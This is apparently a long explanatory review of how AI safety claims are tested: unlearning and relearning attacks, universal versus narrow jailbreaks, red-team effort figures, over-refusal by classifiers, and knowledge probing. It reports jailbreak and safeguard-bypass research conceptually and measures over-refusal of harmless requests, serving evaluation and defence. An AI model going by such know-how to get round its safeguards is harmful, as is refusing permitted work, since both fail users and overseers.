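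Other studies that compare unlearning with retraining mostly find that unlearning falls short. *UNO* (2025) applied the same brief fine-tuning to image generators, and on a set of celebrity photographs every unlearned model regained the forgotten feature more readily than the retrained one. Results on other images differed sharply. The method proposed in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted fine-tuning better than three older methods but less well than retraining.

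Comparisons between unlearning methods also need similar starting points, because a method that leaves 10 per cent accuracy has more room to rise than one that leaves 40. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore attacks every saved version of each model and compares versions that had nearly equal accuracy and similar general ability before the attack.

An unlearned model can match a good comparison model exactly and still reveal a fact that a patient or regulator may want removed. This can happen when the fact appears in several documents and the developer leaves only one of them out of the comparison model's training data, because the comparison model will still learn the fact from the others. For hazardous knowledge, the developer has to leave out everything that teaches the subject, not just a list of documents.

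### When the comparison model costs too much

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls retraining computationally infeasible for modern language models. A company that could afford to retrain would have little need for unlearning. Testers use several substitutes for retraining.

| Substitute | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent facts | Fine-tune on some forgotten facts and test others that nobody could infer from them. | It does not suit skills such as programming. |
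| Invented facts | Teach made-up facts by fine-tuning, then unlearn them. The model before this step is the comparison model. | Facts learned this way may be easier to remove. |
| An older model | Apply the elicitation to a model released before the facts existed. | The two models may differ in other ways. |
| A public pair of models | Apply the elicitation to models that others have trained with and without the material. | Few exist, and they are small. |

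The weakness of invented facts as a test of unlearning is serious because many studies rely on them. Deeb and Roger found that two of their three methods left the model below 35 per cent accuracy on the invented birth years even after fine-tuning, close to the 31.2 per cent of the model that had never learned them. Both methods failed on facts from the original training. A method may therefore pass a test based on TOFU or a similar dataset and still not work on what a model learned from the web.

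For biology, O'Brien and colleagues have published models with 6.9 billion parameters, some trained on all the data and others on data filtered to remove documents on dangerous topics. Filtering is itself a safeguard, but the models also let testers check an elicitation method. If a planned fine-tuning run also raises the filtered model's score, the run teaches some of the answers. A much larger model might learn more from the same run, so the effect may differ in size.

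If the hospital that wants to remove Anna Lind's patient number added its letters to an existing model by fine-tuning, it can do better than any of these substitutes. It can repeat the fine-tuning without the letters that contain her number, which produces a true comparison model in one run. It should then give both models the same prompts and, if it plans to release the weights, the same further training.

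## What does robust refusal mean?

Developers often leave hazardous knowledge in a model and train the model not to share it. In refusal training, they fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for declining, so that it also refuses similar requests it has never seen. They then add safeguards around the model. OpenAI, for example, uses automated classifiers that check messages and block those that look harmful, and searches past use for signs of abuse (offline detection).

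A refusal can come from the model or from the software around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one set of weights with two sets of safeguards, strict for the general public and looser for vetted users. The claim "Fable 5.1 refuses to write this attack" may therefore be true of the product but not of the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that people who download a model can switch off the classifiers and remove the trained refusals.

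### Requests and wordings

The claim "this model refuses harmful requests" covers two sets at once: the harmful requests q and the ways p of putting them. Write Comply(q, p) for "the model complies with request q when somebody puts it in way p". The strictest version of the claim is

∀q ∀p: ¬Comply(q, p)

A single compliance refutes it. Two more serious failures are

∀q ∃p: Comply(q, p), or "every request has some wording that works"

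∃p ∀q: Comply(q, p), or "one wording works for every request"

Researchers call a wording of the second kind a universal jailbreak. If one exists, every request has a wording that works, namely that one. The reverse does not follow, as an invented model shows:

| Request | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a computer worm | Complies | Refuses | Refuses |
| Forge a prescription | Refuses | Complies | Refuses |
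| Make a nerve agent | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |

Every row contains a compliance, so each request has some wording that works, but no column consists only of compliances, so no single wording works for every request. The developer could truthfully say that none of these wordings is a universal jailbreak, even though the model will help with all three crimes.

An average refusal rate does not show the difference. This model complies in three cells out of nine. If all three were in the column for wording A, the average would be the same, but wording A would be a universal jailbreak. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but readers cannot tell whether the remaining 8.5 per cent are scattered or come from a few wordings that work on almost every request.

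Testers define "universal" more loosely than the formula does. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a jailbreak is universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests, and says the ones it found extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Accuracy matters because an attack can also make the model less capable. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some jailbreaks cut a model's score on a difficult science test from 74 to as low as 32 per cent.

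### Which attackers need a universal jailbreak?

Someone who wants only the worm needs the model to comply just once in the first row, and doesn't care whether the same wording would also produce a nerve agent. A developer who wants to stop such people has to show that every wording of that request fails.

Other attackers need many answers. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes universal jailbreaks as enabling harmful processes that, unlike a single toxic reply, require many interactions with the model. Somebody trying to grow a virus will run into problems they could not have listed in advance. Suppose the project raises 30 questions and each new wording takes two hours to find. Finding a separate wording for each question would take 60 hours, but finding one universal jailbreak would take two.

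An attacker who has a list of wordings can also try them all. In the invented example, anyone who knows A, B and C gets an answer to each request within three attempts. If the whole procedure counts as one elicitation, it works for every request even though no single wording does. The order of the quantifiers therefore matters mainly because an attacker without a single wording that always works must find more wordings, and each failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice and close the account.

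### What do bug bounties and red teams test?

Anthropic ran a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, for the first version of its classifiers. It was particularly interested in universal jailbreaks, and participants found one. A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks doesn't show whether each dangerous request has its own wording that gets past the safeguards.

Outside testers examined both questions for Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the safeguards on hacking tasks and found no universal jailbreak. It also failed to get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, although four sessions produced one when a weaker second model supplied the critical steps. Gray Swan, another security company, counted how many individual requests succeeded. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for none of 100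 harmful questions and for two of 100 questions with both harmful and legitimate uses.

The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks had political consequences in June 2026. Amazon researchers had bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Three days after the model's release, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for all users because it could not check their nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the jailbreak minor because every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration. The think tank CNAS (2026) wrote in late June that the severity was still contested. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The Amazon result was a counterexample to the claim that the safeguards block every request of this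 kind, but it did not contradict Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, no matter how many tasks it works on. Anthropic's statement that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1 is therefore a weaker claim than "no universal jailbreak", because a universal jailbreak that took months of specialist work to find might not be critical.

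### Testing the claims in system cards

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) collected 56 claims about self-harm, violence and bias from the developers' system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Users could test 29 of these claims by prompting. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or test procedures that outsiders cannot repeat. The researchers also examined 97 harmful requests from a standard refusal test, which were relevant to only 17 of the 29 claims.

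A model's compliance with a harmful request is not evidence against every safety claim. One card warns that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts". This is an existential claim, so a successful attempt would confirm it. The researchers identified 11 claims that compliance would count against, and the 97 requests covered nine of them.

Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the original requests and GPT-5.5 refused 93. Software then produced 1,836 rewordings meant to preserve the harmful intent, and the researchers gave them to both models. Automated graders flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but complied with a rewording. Three people checked these cases and confirmed only 19.

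| What the researchers counted | Refusals that became compliance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings of requests that the model had refused | 19 of 3,417 | 0.6% |
| Refused requests with at least one successful rewording | 11 of 167 | 6.6% |
| Covered refusal claims with at least one counterexample | 6 of 9 | 67% |

The first two rows count each model separately. All three percentages come from the same 19 compliances. The first percentage suits a claim that rewording rarely works. The second suits a claim that the model refuses a request no matter how it is worded, and the third suits a claim that the system card's statements hold without exception.

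The third figure is the most open to dispute, because one counterexample refutes a claim only if the claim is universal. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 states that the model "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs", in a passage about one bias test. Moshood and colleagues counted a reply that listed racial slurs as a counterexample. Anthropic could answer that the sentence described only the results of that test. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another on which claims a compliance would count against. A card that named the prompts its claims covered would prevent this argument. For the other three covered claims, the researchers report "no counterexample observed" and do not treat the claims as verified. They checked only the cases that the graders flagged, so they may have missed some compliances.

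Of the 312 flagged cases, 159 involved rewordings that no longer had the harmful intent. In a sample of 150 rewordings from the whole collection, 89 per cent had kept that intent, compared with 28 per cent of those flagged. A model is likely to answer a request that has accidentally been reworded into a harmless one, so a search for failures also picks up these faulty rewordings. Testers who report automated counts without checking them can make a model look much worse than it is.

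### How much effort does a jailbreak take?

Anthropic concedes that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, which fits the theoretical results on long prompts. The UK AI Security Institute reports a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by late 2025. If testers graded safeguards only as broken or unbroken, all those systems would get the same grade, even though some took far longer to break than others. Testers therefore measure the effort, which puts a budget into the claim:

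Robust refusal means that, for every wording p that an attacker of stated skill can find within budget B, the model complies with at most a share t of the harmful requests in a domain.

With FAR.AI's definition, t is three quarters. The effort needed to break the safeguards is the smallest B at which the claim becomes false.

The institute tested two systems, released six months apart, for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took over seven hours and required a new attack. In 2026, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the institute had needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

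FAR.AI measures an attacker's effort in money. It ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Universal jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Earlier system, biology | 10 minutes | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Later system, biology | Over 7 hours | Yes |
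| UK AI Security Institute, reported by The Decoder | GPT-5.5, cybersecurity | 6 hours | Yes |
| Anthropic | Its second-generation classifiers | Over 1,700 hours in total | No, but one high-risk flaw |
| Trajectory Labs, reported by Anthropic | Fable 5.1, cybersecurity | About 74 hours | No |
| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5, all domains tested | $58 | Yes |
| FAR.AI | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,000 (estimate) | None found |

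If an expert in this table succeeds after seven hours, an equally skilled person can succeed in seven hours or less, because the expert may have taken a slow route. A team's failure after 1,700 hours puts no upper limit on the time needed. The 1,700 hours are also a total that may combine many people's repeated efforts, so they cannot be compared directly with one expert's seven.

The result also depends on the attacker. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Penligent, a security vendor, reports that according to OpenAI's system card, the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the GPT-5.6 launch, some within hours. OpenAI had blocked those particular attacks by release, which may explain part of the difference. The attackers' expertise probably explains some of it too. FAR.AI notes that skilled attackers found about ten times as many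 universal jailbreaks for some models, and it describes its results as a floor rather than a certificate of security.

The number of hours an expert needs to break a defence is still useful for comparing defences and seeing whether they are improving, since a defence that takes an expert a working day to break will keep out most novices. But the figure can become outdated if attackers automate the work, and in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a method that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The figure also doesn't apply to people who copy a finished jailbreak, though a company that hosts its model can block a published attack.

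Progress has also been uneven across domains. The institute found it much easier to break the same model's safeguards outside biology, and sometimes needed no jailbreak at all. A developer who reports that breaking a model's safeguards took seven hours should therefore name the domain tested.

### Refusing harmless requests

A program that answers every message with "No" satisfies the strictest refusal claim. It fails the mirror claim, that the model helps with every harmless request h however the user words it:

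∀h ∀p: Comply(h, p)

Researchers call failures of this second claim over-refusal. One wrongly refused question disproves the universal version, so developers normally report a rate. Anthropic's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but they raised refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. The second version refused 0.05 per cent of harmless questions during a month of use and would add about 1 per cent to computing costs. At that rate, a service receiving 100 million harmless questions a day would refuse 50,000 of them. The refusals probably affect mostly biologists, security staff and others whose ordinary work resembles what the classifiers are built to detect.

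Anthropic makes some of these errors on purpose. It sets its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, called a safety margin, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It acknowledges that this classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic later retuned its biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests.

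A developer who reports only resistance to jailbreaks can always improve the figure by making the model refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. This can also weaken security, because if the model refuses to help a defender find a flaw, the flaw may go unrepaired. But resistance can improve without a matching increase in refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic's second classifiers resisted attacks better than the first and refused fewer harmless questions.

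### Reporting the boundary

Average and worst-case scores can both stop distinguishing between models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refuse over 95 per cent of plain harmful requests, while every system the UK institute tested eventually failed under expert attack. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which looks for prompts that a model passes about half the time. A model passes by refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one.

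The method borrows a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model. Each language model has an ability θ and each prompt a difficulty β, and the probability of a pass is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

When a model's ability equals a prompt's difficulty, the model's probability of passing, P, is one half. Such prompts are the most informative, because the information from one trial is proportional to P(1 − P). That product is 0.25 when P is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when P is 99 per cent, so one trial on a prompt that the model passes half the time gives about as much information as 25 trials on a prompt that it almost always passes.

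Wang and colleagues set the difficulties by running nine open models 40 times on each prompt. They place a new model on this scale by giving it prompts near its estimated ability. If the model is too strong or too weak for the existing prompts, a search program combines requests with features that make them harder until it finds new prompts near the boundary.

They tried this on five more models. The table gives each one's estimated ability as its chance of passing a prompt that a model of average ability among the original nine would pass half the time.

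| Model | Refuses the harmful request | Helps with the harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 97% | 10% |
| phi-4 | 90% | 44% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 86% | 24% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 73% | 61% |
| granite-4.1-8b | 57% | 37% |

Falcon-H1R-7B is the best of the five models at refusing harmful requests, but it also refuses the most harmless ones, nine out of ten at this difficulty. A buyer who saw only the first column would choose it without knowing this. But phi-4 is second best in both columns, so a model can refuse harmful requests well without being among the worst at over-refusal.

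The method's main weakness for security is its choice of 50 per cent. An attacker who can easily repeat a request may need only a wording that works once in a hundred tries. Testers can use the formula to estimate where that happens, but only if it fits the model well far from the boundary, and it does not always fit well even near the boundary. For harmful requests, the predicted pass rates of the nine original models typically differed from the observed rates by 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model, while chance alone would account for about 8.

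A single scale also assumes that prompts rank in roughly the same order of difficulty for every model. A model with one unusual weakness, such as a universal jailbreak that works on no other model, can get a high ability estimate and still be easy to break for anyone who knows the wording.

The estimates can also shift by much more than their stated error. Falcon-H1R-7B's ability to refuse harmful requests was estimated at 4.91 in the first quick test, 3.60 with the full set of original prompts and 3.28 after the search had added new prompts. The last two estimates each had a standard error of about 0.03. Three of the five new models were outside the range of the original nine on this measure, and leading commercial models may be even further outside it. For harmful requests, the method also relies on language models to write the prompts and judge the replies, without the kind of human check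 that reduced Moshood and colleagues' count of apparent failures from 312 to 19.

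## When does a model know a fact?

Suppose one of the letters used to train the hospital's assistant mentions that Anna Lind is allergic to penicillin. A nurse should get this fact from the assistant however she words the question, but Anna Lind's neighbour should not get it at all. Suppose the hospital audits the assistant by asking about the allergy in five wordings, none of which names the drug.

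| Wording | Reply |
|---|---|
| What is Anna Lind allergic to? | Penicillin |
| Complete the sentence: Anna Lind has an allergy to … | Penicillin |
| Which medicine should nobody give Anna Lind? | Aspirin |
| Does Anna Lind react badly to any drug? | Yes, to penicillin |
| I'm about to treat Anna Lind. Any allergies? | I don't know |

The assistant is right three times out of five. That counts as knowing the fact in a privacy audit, because the neighbour needs only one wording that works, but not in a reliability audit, because a nurse who uses the third wording gets a wrong and possibly dangerous answer.

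The right standard therefore depends on the audit's purpose. An audit for hazardous or private facts should count a fact as known if at least one fair prompt yields it, where a fair prompt neither contains the answer nor teaches it. An audit for reliability should require the right answer under every ordinary wording. These standards can still lead to mistakes, but less harmful ones. The hospital may block a fact that would rarely have leaked, or a nurse may check a chart unnecessarily. If the standards were swapped, the privacy auditor would clear a model that leaks the allergy under three wordings, and the reliability auditor would approve one that gives nurses the wrong drug.

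The privacy auditor must also allow for guessing. Penicillin is a very common drug allergy, so a model that had never seen the letters might name it for any patient. Asking about patients with other allergies would expose such guessing, as would asking a comparison model the same questions.

### What philosophers require

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) applies five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. The first equates knowledge with true belief, where believing a fact also requires believing everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. The second adds that the model must have some justification. The third requires the model to have reached its answer by aiming at the truth, and the fourth requires the belief to lead to correct predictions about relevant matters. The fifth treats knowledge as a basic notion that can't be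 broken down further.

Most tests of language models have required much less. Fierro and colleagues note that under the usual method, a model counts as knowing a fact if it completes one sentence correctly. They also found that researchers who edit facts in models often use one wording to decide what the model knows but several to decide whether the edit worked. When they surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions of knowledge.

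An auditor can still use parts of these definitions. Justification doesn't matter to the privacy audit, since the neighbour learns about the allergy whether or not the model has grounds for its answer. But the reliability audit should test whether the model can apply the fact. Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, so a model that names the penicillin allergy and then approves amoxicillin does not know the fact in the sense a nurse needs.

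### Knowledge as a lower bound

Early tests used models such as BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) gave BERT the prompt "DirectX is developed by ___", and its first choice was Intel. When they changed "developed" to "created", it correctly chose Microsoft. They argued that a model may fail a prompt and still know the fact, so the score from any single prompt is only a lower bound on its knowledge.

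To raise the bound, they collected phrasings from Wikipedia and made others by translating prompts into German and back. They tested these on LAMA, a set of facts covering 41 relations, such as place of birth. With the smaller version of BERT, handwritten prompts had scored 31.1 per cent. The best single prompt for each relation scored 34.1 per cent, and a weighted combination of prompts scored 39.6 per cent. When a fact counted as known if any prompt produced the right answer, the score was 52.6 per cent.

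A hazard audit would report the last figure, but guessing could account for much of it. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) report in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* that the five most common answers for each relation cover 48 per cent of the facts in LAMA. Prompts that together produced those five answers for each relation would score 48 per cent even if the model ignored who or what the question was about.

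### Do better prompts find knowledge or supply it?

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, raised the score by optimising embeddings that need not match real words. Their method, OptiPrompt, scored 48.6 per cent on LAMA, 6.4 points above the best earlier method. They then asked whether BERT really contained all these extra facts.

The researchers had tuned the prompts on other facts about the same relations. Those facts helped predict some of the test answers, even though Dante's birthplace reveals nothing about John Donne's. When the researchers trained a simple word-counting program on the tuning facts, it got 24.6 per cent of LAMA right without any language model. It had learned, for instance, that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe and that organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA.

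As a further control, they optimised prompts for a network with BERT's design but random weights, which cannot know any facts. OptiPrompt still got some answers right, mostly by making the network give the most common answer for a relation. Zhong and colleagues then called a fact easy if it could be predicted from the tuning facts, either by the word-counting program or by a BERT retrained after some or all of its weights were randomised. They called the remaining facts hard.

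| Prompts | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Best single prompts from Jiang and colleagues | 34.1% | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt, an automatic search over words | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

From the first row to the last, accuracy rises 34 points on easy facts and 9 on hard ones, so most of the improvement is on facts that the tuning data could have supplied. The smaller rise on hard facts suggests that BERT held more facts than the handwritten prompts revealed, although Zhong and colleagues concede that some hard facts may be predictable in ways they did not find.

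Cao and colleagues were more sceptical. They built a second test with the same relations but evenly spread answers, and the score of the larger BERT with handwritten prompts fell from 30.4 to 16.5 per cent. The model's five most frequent answers for each relation still made up 52 per cent of its replies, though the five most common correct answers now covered less than 8 per cent of the facts.

They also found that some higher-scoring prompts were about the wrong fact. When LAMA tested for the city where somebody had worked, "used to work in" scored 11 per cent, while "was born in" scored 40 per cent because it happened to elicit cities that were common answers. They concluded that better prompts fit the test's answers rather than retrieve more knowledge. The gain on Zhong and colleagues' hard facts suggests that this conclusion is too sweeping, but a correct answer should count towards the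 lower bound only if the prompt and the commonness of the answer cannot explain it.

### Right in one wording and wrong in another

Current chat models can answer plain questions, but the wording still affects their answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* used software to reword questions and discard versions whose meaning had changed. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, human annotators agreed with the software's judgements about 97 per cent of the time. The models answered without random sampling, so differences between replies came from the wording.

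| Model | Right in at least one wording | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49.2% | 38.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 19.8% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.8% | 9.1% | 2.1% |

These are older models, and stronger ones tend to be more consistent. Still, GPT-4.1 counts as knowing about half the facts by the privacy standard and a quarter by the reliability standard, and for GPT-4o the two figures differ by a factor of four. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that rewording benchmark questions produced at least two different answers for 15 to 30 per cent of them.

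This instability mostly doesn't show in average scores. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, rewording usually changed a model's overall accuracy by less than 5 points, because some questions went from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compared the overall distributions of scores for two styles of question and found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests, possibly because changes in opposite directions cancelled out there too.

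One proposed remedy is to have the model reword the question several times before it answers. This increased the share of correct answers for six of seven models. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9 to 12 per cent, but its wrong answers rose from 40 to 68 per cent because it answered "I don't know" much less often. This change might help somebody hunting for secrets, who can check the answers elsewhere, but it makes the model worse for a nurse.

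### Stored but not recalled

Calderon and colleagues build both standards into their definitions. A model encodes a fact if at least one prompt that closely resembles the original source brings it out, and knows the fact if it answers every question in a set correctly. If g(q) is the share of correct replies to prompt q, E the source-like prompts and Q the questions, then

encodes: ∃q ∈ E: g(q) > 0.5

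knows: ∀q ∈ Q: g(q) > 0.5

E consists of two prompts that quote the source, a Wikipedia article, up to just before the answer. Q has four questions, two in each direction. A question in one direction might be "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", and a question in the other might be "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of 2,150 facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. Reasoning cut these failures to 11 or 12 per cent. Many of the failures involved rarely viewed topics. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of facts from the least visited pages, but could directly recall only 63.3 per cent of those it had encoded.

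A privacy auditor who only asks questions may therefore miss many leaks. Someone who has the first half of a hospital letter can paste it in and ask the assistant to continue, which is a fair prompt as long as that half doesn't contain the answer. The threshold of 0.5 suits research better than either audit. A private fact that appears in three out of eight replies has leaked even though it falls below the threshold, and a nurse needs an allergy warning to be right far more than half the time.

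A smaller hint can also help. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, supplied only the first token of the correct answer, as if starting the reply with "Pen". When the answer was at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors made by 16 open models. A random first token made accuracy worse.

But "Pen" also rules out most drugs, so the hint itself may have helped the model complete the name correctly. To test whether the models also recognised correct beginnings, Sok and colleagues compared them with wrong ones that named the same type of thing and that the model had rated equally likely. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, which suggests that they did recognise them. When the researchers tried different first characters without using the correct answer, they gained little, because the models preferred their own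 wrong beginnings. A privacy audit should include hints taken from the correct answer if an attacker could plausibly have them, for example if a neighbour knows somebody's initials.

### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by how a model ranks possible answers rather than by what it says. They pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one. If S(q, a) is a score for answer a to question q, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer a scores higher than the wrong answer b:

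K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs)

Their full definition averages K over all paraphrases of the question. A model knows a fact perfectly if K is 1.

The score can be external or internal. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, such as its probability of producing an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe trained on the model's internal activity to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers clearly better than every external score does.

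Asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, the model Gemma 2 9B was confused by a BMW engine that is also called B58:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | Near 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | Near 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | Near 0 | 0.465 |

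Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranked by probability, "Volvo" is above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" is above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1.

Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. In all three models tested, the probe beat the best external score for every type of question, by a relative average of 40 per cent (equivalent to a rise from 50 to 70 per cent of pairs). The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama, which was much better at judging answers it was given than at producing them.

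For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2 per cent when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1 per cent.

Another prompt might have brought the answers out. Because of the cost, the researchers used only one wording of each question, which they repeated a thousand times. Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may be ordinary knowledge that needs the right context.

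The probe's success also needs careful interpretation. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something, and that false answers based on familiar associations can produce almost the same activity as true ones. Ranking rival answers to one question is a stronger test than labelling separate statements true or false. But the probe had been trained on about 2,000 other questions about the same four relations, so a randomised-model control like Zhong and colleagues' would be useful here too.

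### Does knowledge count if no prompt reaches it?

For a reliability audit, a model does not know a fact that never appears in its replies, because a nurse cannot use it. If a developer builds the probe into the product to choose among many sampled answers, the auditor should test the product in that form. When Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers per question, average accuracy rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It would have reached 32 per cent if the samples had always included the correct answer.

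In a hazard or privacy audit, whether a model knows a fact depends on how people can access the model. If they can use it only through a chat window, a fact that no prompt within the stated limits reveals should not count as known. But the auditor should also test whether the model recognises the fact. The question "Is Anna Lind allergic to penicillin?" contains the answer, so a "yes" proves little by itself. If the auditor asks the same question about 20 drugs and the model says yes only to penicillin, the model has revealed the allergy, because nothing in the questions singled out penicillin.

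Once the weights are public, hidden knowledge should count if a probe or fine-tuning can extract it. A probe reveals more when the possible answers are easier to list. It can rank all the common blood groups because there are only a few. A person's spouse could be any of about 8 billion people, but Gekhman and colleagues' probe only had to rank the right name above wrong ones the model had generated. For a long recipe, somebody would have to write the correct version before the probe could pick it out.

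## What can support a claim about every prompt?

One reply that names penicillin proves that the hospital's assistant can reveal Anna Lind's allergy. If none of the prompts the hospital tries reveals the allergy, the hospital still needs an argument about the prompts it did not try. The available arguments cover very different elicitation sets.

| Evidence | Elicitations it covers | What it gives |
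|---|---|---|
| Random tests without a failure | Prompts drawn from the tested distribution | An upper limit on the average failure rate |
| Forecast from the worst tested prompts | A larger draw from the same distribution | An estimate of the worst prompt |
| Certificate | Every input in a narrow, exactly defined set | Proof for that set |
| Differential privacy | Anything anybody later does with the model | A limit on what one training record adds |
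| Exact retraining | Anything anybody later does with the model | Proof that the deleted data have no influence |
| Filtered training data | The attacks that testers tried | Measured resistance |

### No failures in a random test

Suppose testers draw 1,000 prompts independently from some distribution, send each one once and see no failures. If the model fails at a rate p on that distribution, the chance of a clean result in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

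(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 trials produce no failures, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than 0.3 per cent, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95 per cent of such tests. At one million uses a day, there may be no failures, but the test cannot rule out 3,000 a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take about three million trials without a failure.

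Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review drug trials, warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is harmless, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to public collections of harmful prompts. Finding no failures on the 520 prompts in AdvBench puts an upper limit of 0.57 per cent on the failure rate. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a test of that size would still find no failures 59 per cent of the time. Reducing the chance of missing the failures to below 5 per cent would take about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight collections Kaur reviewed has 2,100. For a true rate of 1 in 100,000, it would take about 300,000 prompts.

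The trials also have to be independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and these tend to succeed or fail together. As a rough correction, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so a thousand prompts count as about 294, and the limit rises from 0.3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

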